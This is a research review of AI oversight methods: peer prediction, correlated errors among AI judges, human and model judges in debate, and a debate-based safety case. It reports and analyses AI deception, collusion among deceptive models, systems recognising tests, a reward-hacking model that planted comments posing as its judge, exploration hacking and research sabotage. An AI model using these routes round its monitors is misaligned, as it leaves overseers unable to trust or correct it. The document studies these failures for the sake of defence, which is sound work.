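Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the models have the same prior beliefs about how the answers are related, honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning no model can expect to gain by lying while the others are honest. No other equilibrium gives any model a higher expected score. When prior beliefs differ, a similar result holds approximately for large groups whose beliefs come from the same distribution. However, the theorems only concern whether models report what they believe, so a model that honestly reports a mistaken belief has no incentive to correct it.

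#### Weak experts and strong participants

The experiments used 37,079 questions with known answers, which the team hid from the scoring procedure. In one experiment, the team trained a model with 8 billion parameters to give deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. Training it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores then restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert model had only 135 million parameters. Training on the verdicts of an ordinary AI judge with 7 billion parameters worked less well.

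Peer prediction could also tell honest models from deceptive ones at size gaps of more than 100 times, while ordinary judges did worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert cannot work out the answer itself, so it relies more on the participants' answers, which makes helpful answers easier to distinguish from misleading ones.

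The pattern was not entirely regular. With participants of 7 billion parameters, an honest model outscored its deceptive twin on 80% of questions when the expert had 0.5 billion parameters, but on only 44% when it had 3 billion. The results were also less favourable when the team asked whether scores tracked correct answers rather than honesty:

| Size of expert or judge (parameters) | Correlation of peer-prediction score with correctness | Correlation of ordinary judge's score with correctness |
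|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

The negative values mean that the larger experts tended to favour wrong answers. Qiu and colleagues note that correlations with a right-or-wrong outcome tend to be low, but that does not explain why some were negative. When averaged by subject, scores had a correlation with accuracy of 0.80 in mathematics but only 0.02 in the humanities. This is a concern for oversight because questions that nobody can mark may have more in common with the humanities than with mathematics.

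Collusion is another weakness, because the theorems only cover a model that lies on its own. In a test with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive models scored higher than honest ones once they made up half the group. A much smaller expert was less vulnerable to this, but the team has no general guarantee against collusion.

### Triangulating AI oversight

Real triangulation would combine methods that can fail for different reasons. To assess whether an AI system is scheming, for example, researchers could use four kinds of evidence:

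| Evidence | What would be reassuring | Why it could be misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural tests | The system behaves well when it has a chance to cheat | The system recognises the tests |
| Readings of model internals | A probe for deception finds nothing | The probe has learned a different feature |
| Debate verdicts | An opposing model cannot show the judge a flaw in the case for safety | Neither debater can find the flaw, or the judge misunderstands it |
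| Planted-flaw results | Reviewers of the safety assessment catch most planted errors | Natural errors are harder to catch |

The planted-flaw results help researchers decide how much weight to give a favourable review, but they do not directly assess the system. A safety case would have to explain how all four support the overall claim.

Scheming would go unnoticed only if several of these methods failed at once. But a system that can recognise tests may also be good at misleading debate judges. Researchers could also create a shared weakness, for instance by using one model to argue in the debate, plant the flaws and label the probe's training data. Perrin's case suggests having separate teams record their verdicts before they see one another's.

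The three-judge formula would not help with a single system, because an agreement rate requires many items. Researchers could use it on a large collection of AI-written safety reports that each method had assessed. For a single system, they would have to argue that a shared failure is unlikely.

Disagreement also needs an explanation. In 1908, Victor Henri's measurements of suspended particles contradicted Albert Einstein's formula for their movement. Perrin ran further experiments instead of simply counting Henri's result as one vote against several, and they supported the formula. Likewise, if a probe indicates deception but the behavioural tests find no sign of it, researchers should find out why before they accept the majority result.

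Asking one model the same question with several prompts is not triangulation, because the answers all draw on the same training and beliefs. Suppose a model's settled opinion is right on 70% of claims, and each prompt elicits that opinion 95% of the time, with errors that are independent between prompts. Any two prompts then agree on 90.5% of claims, and the three-judge formula estimates each prompt's accuracy at 95%, when it is actually 68%. The formula has measured how reliably the prompts elicit the model's opinion, not how often that opinion is true. Using different models helps only if they make different mistakes, and *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) warns that they can also fail in the same ways.

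## Do different checkers make independent mistakes?

Juries of AI models, accuracy estimates based on agreement, and safety arguments that combine several methods all rely on checkers making different mistakes. When judges share mistakes, the three-judge formula can overestimate their accuracy. Suppose three judges are each right on 70% of yes-or-no claims, and the correlation between any two judges' errors is 0.39, the average Kohli reports in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026). Any two judges then agree on 74% of claims, compared with 58% if their errors were independent, and the formula gives an accuracy of 85% rather than the true 70%.

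Researchers consistently find that language models share errors. They disagree about how much a panel of models is still worth.

### How often two judges accept the same false claim

Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the shares of false claims that two judges wrongly accept, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between their errors. Gorbett and colleagues give the rate of false agreement, the share of false claims that both accept, as

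$$FA=p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

If each judge accepts 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, both accept 1%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both accept 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.09, or 3.7%. The second judge then catches 63% of the false claims the first one accepts, instead of 90%.

An accurate second judge can reduce false agreement more than a less accurate one, even if its errors are less independent of the first judge's. Suppose the first judge accepts 10% of false claims. If the second accepts 40%, and its errors are independent of the first's, 4% of false claims will get past both judges. If the second accepts only 5%, 3.1% will get past both, even if the two judges' errors have a correlation of 0.4.

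### How many independent judges a panel is worth

For a panel of $k$ judges whose errors have an average pairwise correlation of $\bar\rho$, the effective number of judges is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\rho}.$$

A panel's effective number of judges is the number of independent judges whose average error would vary as little as the panel's. As the panel grows, this number approaches $1/\bar\rho$, where $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. With a correlation of 0.3, a panel of any size is worth at most about 3.3 independent judges.

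Kohli measured how independent the errors of nine models were. The models came from seven families and were released in 2024 and 2025. They read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether one sentence implied the other, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the right answer. The nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs (5.1%), when fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time.

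Majority voting was right on 72.0% of items, about the same as the best single judge's 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Dawid and Skene's method reached 70.7%, slightly worse than majority voting.

Some of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, so the human majority was not always clearly right. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the panel was still equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges. About half of the wrong verdicts on the 51 items were mistaken claims of contradiction, a shared tendency that explains part of the overlap. Rewording the prompt or reversing the order of the options made almost no difference, and asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the effective number of judges to 1.94.

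Hossain and colleagues tested ten judges, using five open models with two styles of prompt each. The judges were asked to choose the better of two responses in 1,133 cases. The average correlation between judges was 0.21, which made the ten equivalent to 3.51 independent judges. The team cautions that this figure does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

#### When the whole panel is wrong

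Chen proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) that correlations between pairs of judges cannot show how often all the judges on a panel are wrong together. Suppose three judges each err on 10 of 100 claims, and any two of them err together on two. All three are wrong on two claims if every pair shares the same two errors, but on none if the shared errors are different for each pair. The error rates and pairwise correlations are identical in both cases.

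Chen gave 67 models 330 mathematics problems, and all of them failed on the same 17 (5.2%). A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that all of them would fail on about 2%. Seventeen is a small count, and a mistake in the answer key would also make every model appear to fail.

The effective number can rise as a panel gets worse. In a controlled test, Hossain and colleagues reversed up to 20% of the reference answers, choosing cases where judges with a shared bias towards one answer position had strongly backed the other response. The accuracy of strong-majority verdicts fell to 79%, but the effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0, probably because the biased judges now erred where the others were right, which lowered the average correlation.

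### Whether better models fail more alike

Two large studies from 2025 found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same band. Their similarity measure subtracts the agreement that independent models of the same accuracy would show. Similarity rose with accuracy, and question difficulty explained little of the rise. The study covered only multiple-choice questions and did not establish a cause.

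*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected from random choice. More accurate models shared more errors, even after the team accounted for models having the same developer.

Newer models appear to continue the trend. Hossain and colleagues found that GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the better response 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together were equivalent to only 1.41 independent judges.

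Wrong reference answers could explain part of this correlation. If 3% of them were wrong, judges that appeared to err 8% of the time would show an error correlation of about 0.3 even if their real mistakes were independent. Hossain and colleagues found that deliberately corrupting reference answers barely changed the correlation among their ten open-model judges. But those judges made far more errors, so a few wrong reference answers would affect the correlation less.

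An overseer can also share errors with the system it is checking. Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges mark free-text answers without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the team controlled for the models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the Llama model had scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% versus 41%).

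### When pooling still helps

The best evidence for panels comes from *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026). Models from different developers each solved a problem without seeing one another's work, and their most common answer determined which of twelve candidate solutions to accept. On 30 competition problems, this method picked a correct solution 56.7% of the time, compared with 36.7% for taking the most common answer among the twelve candidates, which all came from one model. The jury also matched or beat four models trained to grade solutions. On a larger set of mathematics problems, a panel of four was unanimous 85% of the time, and 99.5% of its unanimous answers were right.

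These models did not make independent errors either, with a correlation of 0.47 between models from different families. The jury worked because two models that both fail a competition problem usually arrive at different numbers, so the correct answer still gets the most votes. On graduate-level science questions with four options, unanimous answers were right only 77% of the time. Some of the shared mistakes came from a common convention, such as giving a quantity in the usual textbook unit.

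When an overseer has to accept or reject a claim, there is only one wrong verdict, so all the checkers that are wrong will agree. Checkers can also make similar errors on open-ended questions. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.83, or about 0.65 on measures less sensitive to extreme values. Averaging the models' estimates cannot remove errors that mostly go in the same direction.

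Repeated answers from one model are even less independent. Liu measured a correlation of 0.68 between repeated attempts by the same model. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), Ding examined graduate science questions that GPT-4.1 had answered 50 times each. On questions where at least 80% of its answers agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. A newer model would be right more often.

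Chen's results help explain why studies disagree about pooling. When models were about equally accurate, a panel of three different models scored an average of 2.7 percentage points higher than three attempts by the best model. When their accuracy differed, the weaker models often outvoted the best one, and the panel did worse than that model alone.

### Different families and different methods

Choosing judges from different model families is the obvious way to seek independence, but it makes only a modest difference.

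| Study | Task | Error correlation within a family | Across families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorbett and colleagues | True-or-false claims, judged by probes | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Kohli | Does one sentence follow from another? | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Chen | Exam questions on mixed subjects | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Liu | Reasoning problems | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Which response is better? (frontier models) | 0.40 | 0.42 |

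Pairing models across families has an even smaller effect on false agreement. For the probes in the table, Gorbett and colleagues found that it lowered false agreement from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, false agreement was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%). The effect is small because about half of false agreement came from the formula's $p_1p_2$ term, which doesn't depend on correlation. Rates for individual pairs of models ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so it makes more sense to measure a particular pair than to rely on who developed the models.

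Mixing models of different ability increased independence more. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between frontier judges and small open ones. Adding five open judges to six frontier ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.88 to 3.83. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, while GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on their own reached 93.3%.

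Judges can also differ in method. Gorbett and colleagues compared the text verdicts of pairs of models with probes on the same pairs, after matching the number of claims each accepted.

| Part of false agreement | Two text verdicts | Two probes |
|---|---|---|
| Expected if errors were independent | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| Added by correlation | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| Total | 13.3% | 9.1% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the probes' greater accuracy. Their errors were at least as correlated as those of the text verdicts. The probes also had an advantage because they were trained on correct labels. The comparison doesn't quite test diversity in method, because it replaced both text verdicts with probes. Triangulation would pair one probe with one text verdict, and their errors could be less correlated.

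Larger differences in method should help more. A proof checker is unlikely to make the same mistakes as a language model, but it can judge only formal claims. Even similar tools can catch more errors together if an objection from any one of them counts. Litvak's AI reviewers, for example, together caught more planted errors than the best one did alone. But this approach also collects every tool's false alarms, which someone then has to check.

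### What would settle the question

Every correlation reported here comes from a task with known answers, because researchers need to know which verdicts were wrong. The figures may not carry over to claims that no expert can judge. Even changing the question format can affect how often models fail together. When Chen asked models graduate science questions with four options, at least one model answered each question correctly. When those questions required a written answer, every model got the same 10 of 79 wrong. With four options, a few models in a large group will usually guess right.

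Gorbett and colleagues also used fixed sets of claims, and they note that checkers' errors may be more correlated when the claims come from the model being overseen. Training that model on overseers' approval would make this worse, because it selects for errors that overseers miss.

A direct test would count how many false claims every checker accepts. It would require a few hundred false claims of the kind that matters, found without the help of the checkers being tested. If at least one checker rejected each of 300 representative false claims, researchers could be 95% confident that the true rate of unanimous acceptance is below 1%. This test would not require any assumption about how the checkers' errors are correlated.

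False claims for testing the checkers are hard to find, because a false claim that every checker accepts looks just like a true one. Any collection of discovered mistakes will therefore contain too few of these shared errors. The consistency floor can prove that some shared errors exist but not that they are rare. Later experiments and planted flaws can supply some kinds of false claims, but nobody has hundreds of known false conclusions about whether an AI system is scheming.

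Researchers could more easily measure how shared errors change as questions approach the limit of what experts can answer. If the rate of unanimous mistakes stayed level up to that limit, that would be some reason to expect a similar rate just beyond it. The evidence so far is mixed. Kohli's panel was equivalent to 2.67 independent judges on the items people found clearest, compared with 2.18 on the whole set, but Goel and colleagues found that errors were only slightly more alike on harder questions.

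## Do human judges and weaker models behave alike?

Many plans for AI oversight leave the final decision to a person, but experiments and the projections based on them often use a weaker model as the judge. The findings are a guide to human oversight only if people and weaker models respond to arguments in similar ways.

### Early experiments and hidden information

In most early debate experiments, the debaters had read a text that the judge had not. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) used this design with models as debaters. Human judges reached 88% accuracy and model judges 76%, and the human judges did better under every protocol. Michael and colleagues had already found that debate worked better than consultancy when people debated about a hidden story. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported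 that training debaters against copies of themselves made a model judge more accurate.

Part of these gains may come from debaters supplying evidence the judge lacks. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used models as "stand-ins for human judges". On tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

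### An experiment with 507 people

The most direct comparison of people and models is *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, by Maria Victoria Carro and colleagues. They chose ten scientific and technical developments that most people know little about, such as nuclear fusion, images of black holes and supersonic aircraft, and wrote ten questions about each. Participants in the debate condition went through four steps:

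1. They chose between a true and a false statement about the whole topic, for example that people have or have not built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound.
2. They chose between two more specific statements and rated their confidence. One pair stated either that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or that it funded research and concluded that such flights were not viable.
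3. They read three rounds of debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each defending one of the specific statements in up to 100 words per turn.
4. They chose between the specific statements again and gave a new confidence rating.

Each person's answer in step 1 showed their prior belief. The team wanted about half of each group to start with the false belief, so that a debate could create mistakes as well as correct them. If one belief was too common, a script removed some responses at random. The debate group ended up with 47 people who held the true belief and 45 who held the false one, but the consultancy group was less balanced, with 48 and 32.

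| What participants did | People | Correct before | Correct after | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Questioned a consultant | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |

The remaining participants discussed the debates with other people or with models. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the protocol had no effect, and the adjustment accounts for the number of tests the team ran.

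The main result therefore comes from 92 people, 23 of whom changed their answer. Nineteen went from wrong to right and four from right to wrong, which is hard to explain by chance. If the people who switched had been a random sample of the group, only 13 or 14 would have moved to the right answer.

The evidence for other conclusions is weaker. The debate group's final accuracy of 57.6% has a margin of error of about ten points, so it is consistent with guessing. The group also started ten points below the consultancy group, which left it more room to improve. Showing that the two protocols differ requires comparing the groups' changes directly; it is not enough that one change was significant and the other was not. The changes differ by about 19 points, with a rough 95% interval of 2 to 36 points, unadjusted for multiple tests.

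People who started with the false general belief improved from 20% to 44% accuracy, but they were still wrong more often than right. The team also suggests that the benefit carries over to related questions, but accuracy on those questions was not significantly better than chance. Consultancy raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100 without making them more accurate.

### The same debates with model judges

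Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to eight models. In one version, the models answered before and after reading. In another, the instructions assigned them either the true or the false belief about the topic, to imitate the mix of beliefs among the human participants. An asterisk marks changes that were significant after adjustment.

| Judge | Accuracy before and after, no assigned belief | Accuracy before and after, assigned beliefs |
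|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% → 90.4%* | 51.5% → 52.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 52.3% → 50.8% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.8% | 53.8% → 60.9%* |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 50.3% → 60.1%* |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 52.5% → 53.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% → 62.8% | 53.1% → 51.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.2% → 58.6% | 63.1% → 43.8%* |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% → 47.5%* | 44.2% → 39.8% |

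With no assigned belief, GPT-5.2 improved and Claude Sonnet 4 got worse, although the drop in Sonnet's accuracy was not quite significant (p = 0.068). Only Gemma's accuracy fell significantly.

These results do not justify the paper's title. Without assigned beliefs, the larger models already answered most questions correctly before the debate, so debate could not have raised their accuracy by 16 points. With assigned beliefs, they started close to 50%, and two of the five improved significantly. The human gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 26 points, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's gain of 10 points is not clearly smaller.

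Assigning a model a belief is also a poor way to simulate not knowing the answer. Sonnet's starting accuracy was 91% when the instructions gave it the true belief and 13% when they gave it the false one, for an average of 52%. The corresponding figures for people in the debate group were 62% and 20%. The instructions also told the models to revise their belief if the debate gave strong enough reasons, so a model that kept the false belief may have been following instructions rather than failing to see the better argument.

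The small models seem to judge differently from the large ones. With no assigned belief, Llama was right 83% of the time when the argument for the correct statement came first and 42% when it came second. Sonnet, which the team tested with assigned beliefs, showed no significant effect of order. An average over "weaker models" therefore combines judges with different weaknesses.

People's confidence was a better guide to whether they were right than models' confidence was. Among people who had read a debate, 61% were right overall, and 74% of those who reported a confidence of at least 75 were right. Models that had been given a false belief tended to be less confident when they were right than when they were wrong.

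### Judges who check and judges who summarise

In the May 2026 study by Elasky and colleagues, debate helped the model judge in three of five pairings. The study suggests that judges benefit when they check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, and the judge could see the whole problem. The consultant defended its own solution and never had to argue for one it judged wrong, which makes this a fairer baseline than the one Carro's team used. Developers could use the judges' verdicts as rewards when they train the stronger model.

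The researchers reviewed samples of the judges' reasoning to see whether the judges had worked through the problem themselves. The table gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had done so.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
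| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate reduced the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points in three of the five pairings. All of the gain came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. In the two pairings that did not benefit, the judge did less of its own checking once the critic had spoken.

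Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, later added mathematics problems and concluded that debate helps only judges above some minimum level of ability. In Carro's results, debate helped people who knew little about the topics but didn't help small models. These findings can be reconciled if ability isn't a single scale, since a person can know less than a small model about nuclear fusion and still be better at noticing that an argument doesn't hold together. A trend fitted to models' general ratings may therefore be a poor guide to where people fall on it.

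### Debaters that learn what the judge rewards

The debaters in these experiments followed prompts. Training would reward whatever wins, including techniques that exploit the judge's weaknesses.

Human judges can be swayed by how a case is argued. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to read a debate between two models about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used extra length, jargon, logical fallacies or anchoring, which exploits people's tendency to give too much weight to what they hear first. These devices shifted verdicts towards the side using them by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four devices ranged from 7 to 11 points, but none was statistically significant on its own.

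Before recruiting participants, Liu and colleagues tried the debates on six models and kept a manipulated debate only if it moved at least one model towards the manipulated side and moved none the other way. Some of the debates that swayed models also swayed people. But participants never read the debates that had failed to sway the models, so the study does not show how well a model's reaction predicts a person's.

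The participants were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. This looks like the order effect in Llama, but there were only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so the gap could mean that two of the stories were easier. Participants whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. This fits the idea that judges do better when they check, but it doesn't show that telling people to look at the evidence would help.

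#### Training against a model judge

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. Without a critic, the model received favourable verdicts more and more often while its accuracy fell. This is reward hacking, in which a system learns to increase its reward without doing the task better. Late in training, nearly all of its solutions contained comments written as if they came from the judge or the critic.

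The team then trained a critic alongside it that received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic, and stayed near its peak as training continued. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%. The stability matters more than the extra two points, because developers without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

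This worked only because the researchers limited the length of the critiques. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They also note that a word limit can prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error.

Other work has found similar results. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) found that training a model against its own judgements, without reference answers, made its answers more convincing but not more correct. The research group Arcadia Alignment simulated training by generating many answers and favouring those that a weak model judge preferred. On ten programming questions, this raised the judge's approval but lowered accuracy. Adding a critic removed the problem, but selecting for more persuasive critiques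 did not clearly help further.

None of these teams trained debaters against human judges, so their work doesn't show how quickly debaters would learn to exploit people, or whether a critic would prevent it. Kenton and colleagues also warn that their judge and debaters had similar designs and training data, and that people overseeing a far more capable system might fail in quite different ways.

#### Juries

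Carro's team cites a 2026 paper by Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues, which argues that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win and that using a diverse jury instead of a single judge might reduce the risk.

Carro and colleagues found some support for human juries. They sorted participants who had read the same debate into 72 juries of three and weighted each vote by the participant's confidence. The juries' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Live discussion made participants more confident but no more accurate.

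Increasing a panel of model judges from three to seven made no significant difference. When three copies of Sonnet had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. But in panels of seven that mixed models and personas, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. None of the debaters had trained against these panels, so the results do not show whether a panel resists exploitation.

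### What a model judge can stand in for

Model judges are useful for finding flaws in a protocol. If a critic can win by writing at length, it is better to learn this from a model judge before hiring hundreds of people. Training also needs far more verdicts than people could supply, so any study of how debaters change during training will probably rely on model judges. And if developers use an older model to judge its successor, as Kenton and colleagues think they might, the model judge is the actual overseer, not a stand-in for a human.

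Researchers cannot use a model judge to find out how often people make mistakes, which mistakes they make, or how much debate helps them. A safety argument that relies on a human judge needs those data from people, especially since theoretical results suggest that even occasional errors by the judge can greatly increase the number of wrong answers during learning.

An experiment could establish how well weaker models can stand in for human judges. People and models would first answer the same questions unaided, and the researchers would keep a set on which both groups did about equally well. Both groups would then judge those questions under the same protocol. Their unaided accuracy would have to match on each type of question, not just overall, because an average can hide a mixture like Sonnet's 91% and 13%. The questions could concern unpublished results, so that the models had not learned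 the answers in training.

Both groups would then judge ordinary debates, debates in which one side uses a rhetorical device, and consultancies in which the consultant chooses its own answer. Each debate would appear in both speaking orders. The researchers should compare which debates mislead each group, as well as how much each group improves. Developers can use models to screen protocols if the same debates mislead people and models. But if the two groups improve equally and different debates mislead them, their similar averages are a coincidence and might not hold for other topics.

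This would require many more participants than any of these studies had. If people changed their minds as often as they did in Carro's experiment, researchers would need about 500 people in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between the effects of debate and consultancy.

In a further stage, researchers could train debaters against the model judge and show people debates from before and after the training. If the model's verdicts became less accurate while people's did not, the debaters would have learned to exploit weaknesses that people don't share. If both became less accurate, experiments with model judges would be a better warning of how human judges could be misled.

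## Arguing for reliable oversight in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It can combine several substitutes for ground truth, such as a detection rate for planted flaws, a theorem about debate and an experiment with human judges. Each of these leaves something open, but people deciding whether to deploy an AI system don't need any one of them to settle the matter alone. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) suggests that several independent arguments could make a decent case even if each one has flaws. The strength of such a case depends on whether the arguments really are independent.

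### Claims, evidence and defeaters

A safety case starts with a top-level claim about the system, which is broken into subclaims until each one rests directly on evidence such as a test result, a proof or an expert survey. Each step includes an argument that the subclaims or evidence are enough to support the claim above them. The safety case also lists defeaters, which are possible facts that would undermine the evidence if true, and explains what has been done about them.

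Suppose a company claims that an AI reviewer is reliable enough to screen safety research because it caught 90 of 100 planted errors. One defeater is that real errors may be harder to catch. The company could answer it by testing the reviewer on real errors found by other means. If the company has no such errors, the defeater stays open, but a reader of the case can at least see the weak point.

The company also has to defend how it breaks up a claim. If it lists three ways the reviewer could fail and rules out each of them, it still has to argue that there isn't a fourth. Buhl and colleagues call this supporting statement a side-claim. For AI systems, the evidence for it is usually that experts have looked hard and found nothing else.

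### A safety case built on debate

Buhl and colleagues imagine a company that uses a slightly superhuman AI system to do AI research. They worry that the system might sabotage the research, for example by faking results. One copy of the system advises staff but cannot run code. The other copy, the agent, works in a data centre with no outside connection. Developers send the agent a question that would take a person one or two weeks to answer, let it work for perhaps 12 hours, receive something like a research paper, and reset the data centre. They don't ask it questions that depend on value judgements.

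The top-level claim is that the agent will not cause unacceptable outcomes. Four claims support it:

1. Training by debate has taught the agent to debate about as well as it can.
2. An agent that debates this well gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays low during deployment.
4. At that error rate, the agent cannot cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

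The main threat to claim 1 is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training cannot reinforce them. A debater might never use a strong counterargument that it doesn't want people to learn about. Its scores would level off, and training would look finished. One possible test is to freeze one debater and keep training its opponent. If the frozen debater's score barely falls, it probably wasn't withholding much. Buhl and colleagues list several ideas of this kind but say that nobody yet knows how to get a robust guarantee.

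Developers cannot support claim 2 by checking the agent's answers, because if they could check them, they would not need debate. The sketch instead compares debate with a hypothetical procedure, M, that would follow every argument and counterargument to the end and put each final question to a simulated human judge. M would take far too much computation to run, but a proof could show that debate gives nearly the same answers. The debate theorems are attempts at such a proof. Someone must also show by other means that M's answers are mostly true, because no theorem about debate can prove that.

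People's verdicts in a debate could be wrong for several reasons. Some expert knowledge may not break down into steps. A debater could also use a word in different senses in different parts of an argument. Each judge sees only one final question, so every step might look right even though the argument as a whole is invalid. And people may answer the final questions badly. Buhl and colleagues would test the verdicts' accuracy with trial debates in subjects with known answers, such as mathematics. In other subjects, they would check whether the verdicts look reasonable and avoid known biases. They note that accuracy in mathematics may not carry over to other subjects, and that people may have biases nobody knows about.

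| Subclaim | Proposed evidence | What rests on judgement that nobody can score |
|---|---|---|
| Training has found the best debating strategies | A proof that debaters of realistic ability can play them, scores that level off, tests for exploration hacking | That exploration hacking is the main danger, which Buhl and colleagues call "mostly a hunch" |
| Debate gives nearly the same answers as M | A mathematical proof | Nothing, if the proof's assumptions hold |
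| Step-by-step argument leads to the truth | Theoretical arguments | Whether real research questions can be settled this way |
| People answer the final questions well enough | Trial debates, checks for known biases | Their accuracy where there is no answer key, and how much error is tolerable |
| Small errors in those answers don't change M's conclusion | None yet | All of it, for most research questions |
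| The error rate stays low in deployment | Checks that continued training works as planned | The verdicts that drive the training |
| The remaining errors can't do serious damage | Expert analysis of threats, a calculation | How many bad actions sabotage would take, and whether the list of threats is complete |

#### Training that continues during deployment

A system that was honest in training might behave differently in use. The sketch deals with this by never ending the training. Developers keep holding debates about the agent's answers and actions, and update it at regular intervals with the same rewards as before. This is only acceptable where a few mistakes between updates cannot do much harm. Buhl and colleagues express the total loss, compared with a perfectly aligned system, as growing no faster than

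$$\rho k\sqrt{T}+\rho\,\varepsilon' T.$$

Here $\rho$ is the most harm that one decision can do, $k$ is the delay before an update (measured in decisions), $T$ is the total number of decisions, and $\varepsilon'$ is the share of cases that a fully trained agent still gets wrong. If the deployment lasts 100 times as long, the square-root term grows tenfold and the other term grows a hundredfold. Continued training can correct an agent that drifts away from what the judge rewards, but it cannot correct mistakes that the judge rewards, so these mistakes come to dominate the loss over a long deployment.

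Claim 4 relies on sabotage needing many bad actions. Suppose it takes at least 30 in a run of 1,000 actions, and the agent's error rate is 1%. The expected number of errors is 10, and if errors are independent, the chance of 30 or more is about one in five million. But an average of 1% could mean that the agent behaves perfectly in 99 runs and badly throughout the hundredth. Sabotage would then succeed in one run in 100. Buhl and colleagues reset the data centre so that errors can't build up from one run to the next, but this doesn't prevent errors from clustering within a run.

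As an extra check, a trained checker debates the finished paper several times, and developers use the paper only if it passes every time. Repetition helps if the judge errs at random, but much less if the paper exploits a bias that the judge has every time. The check could also miss a paper whose statements are all true but misleading, as Buhl and colleagues acknowledge.

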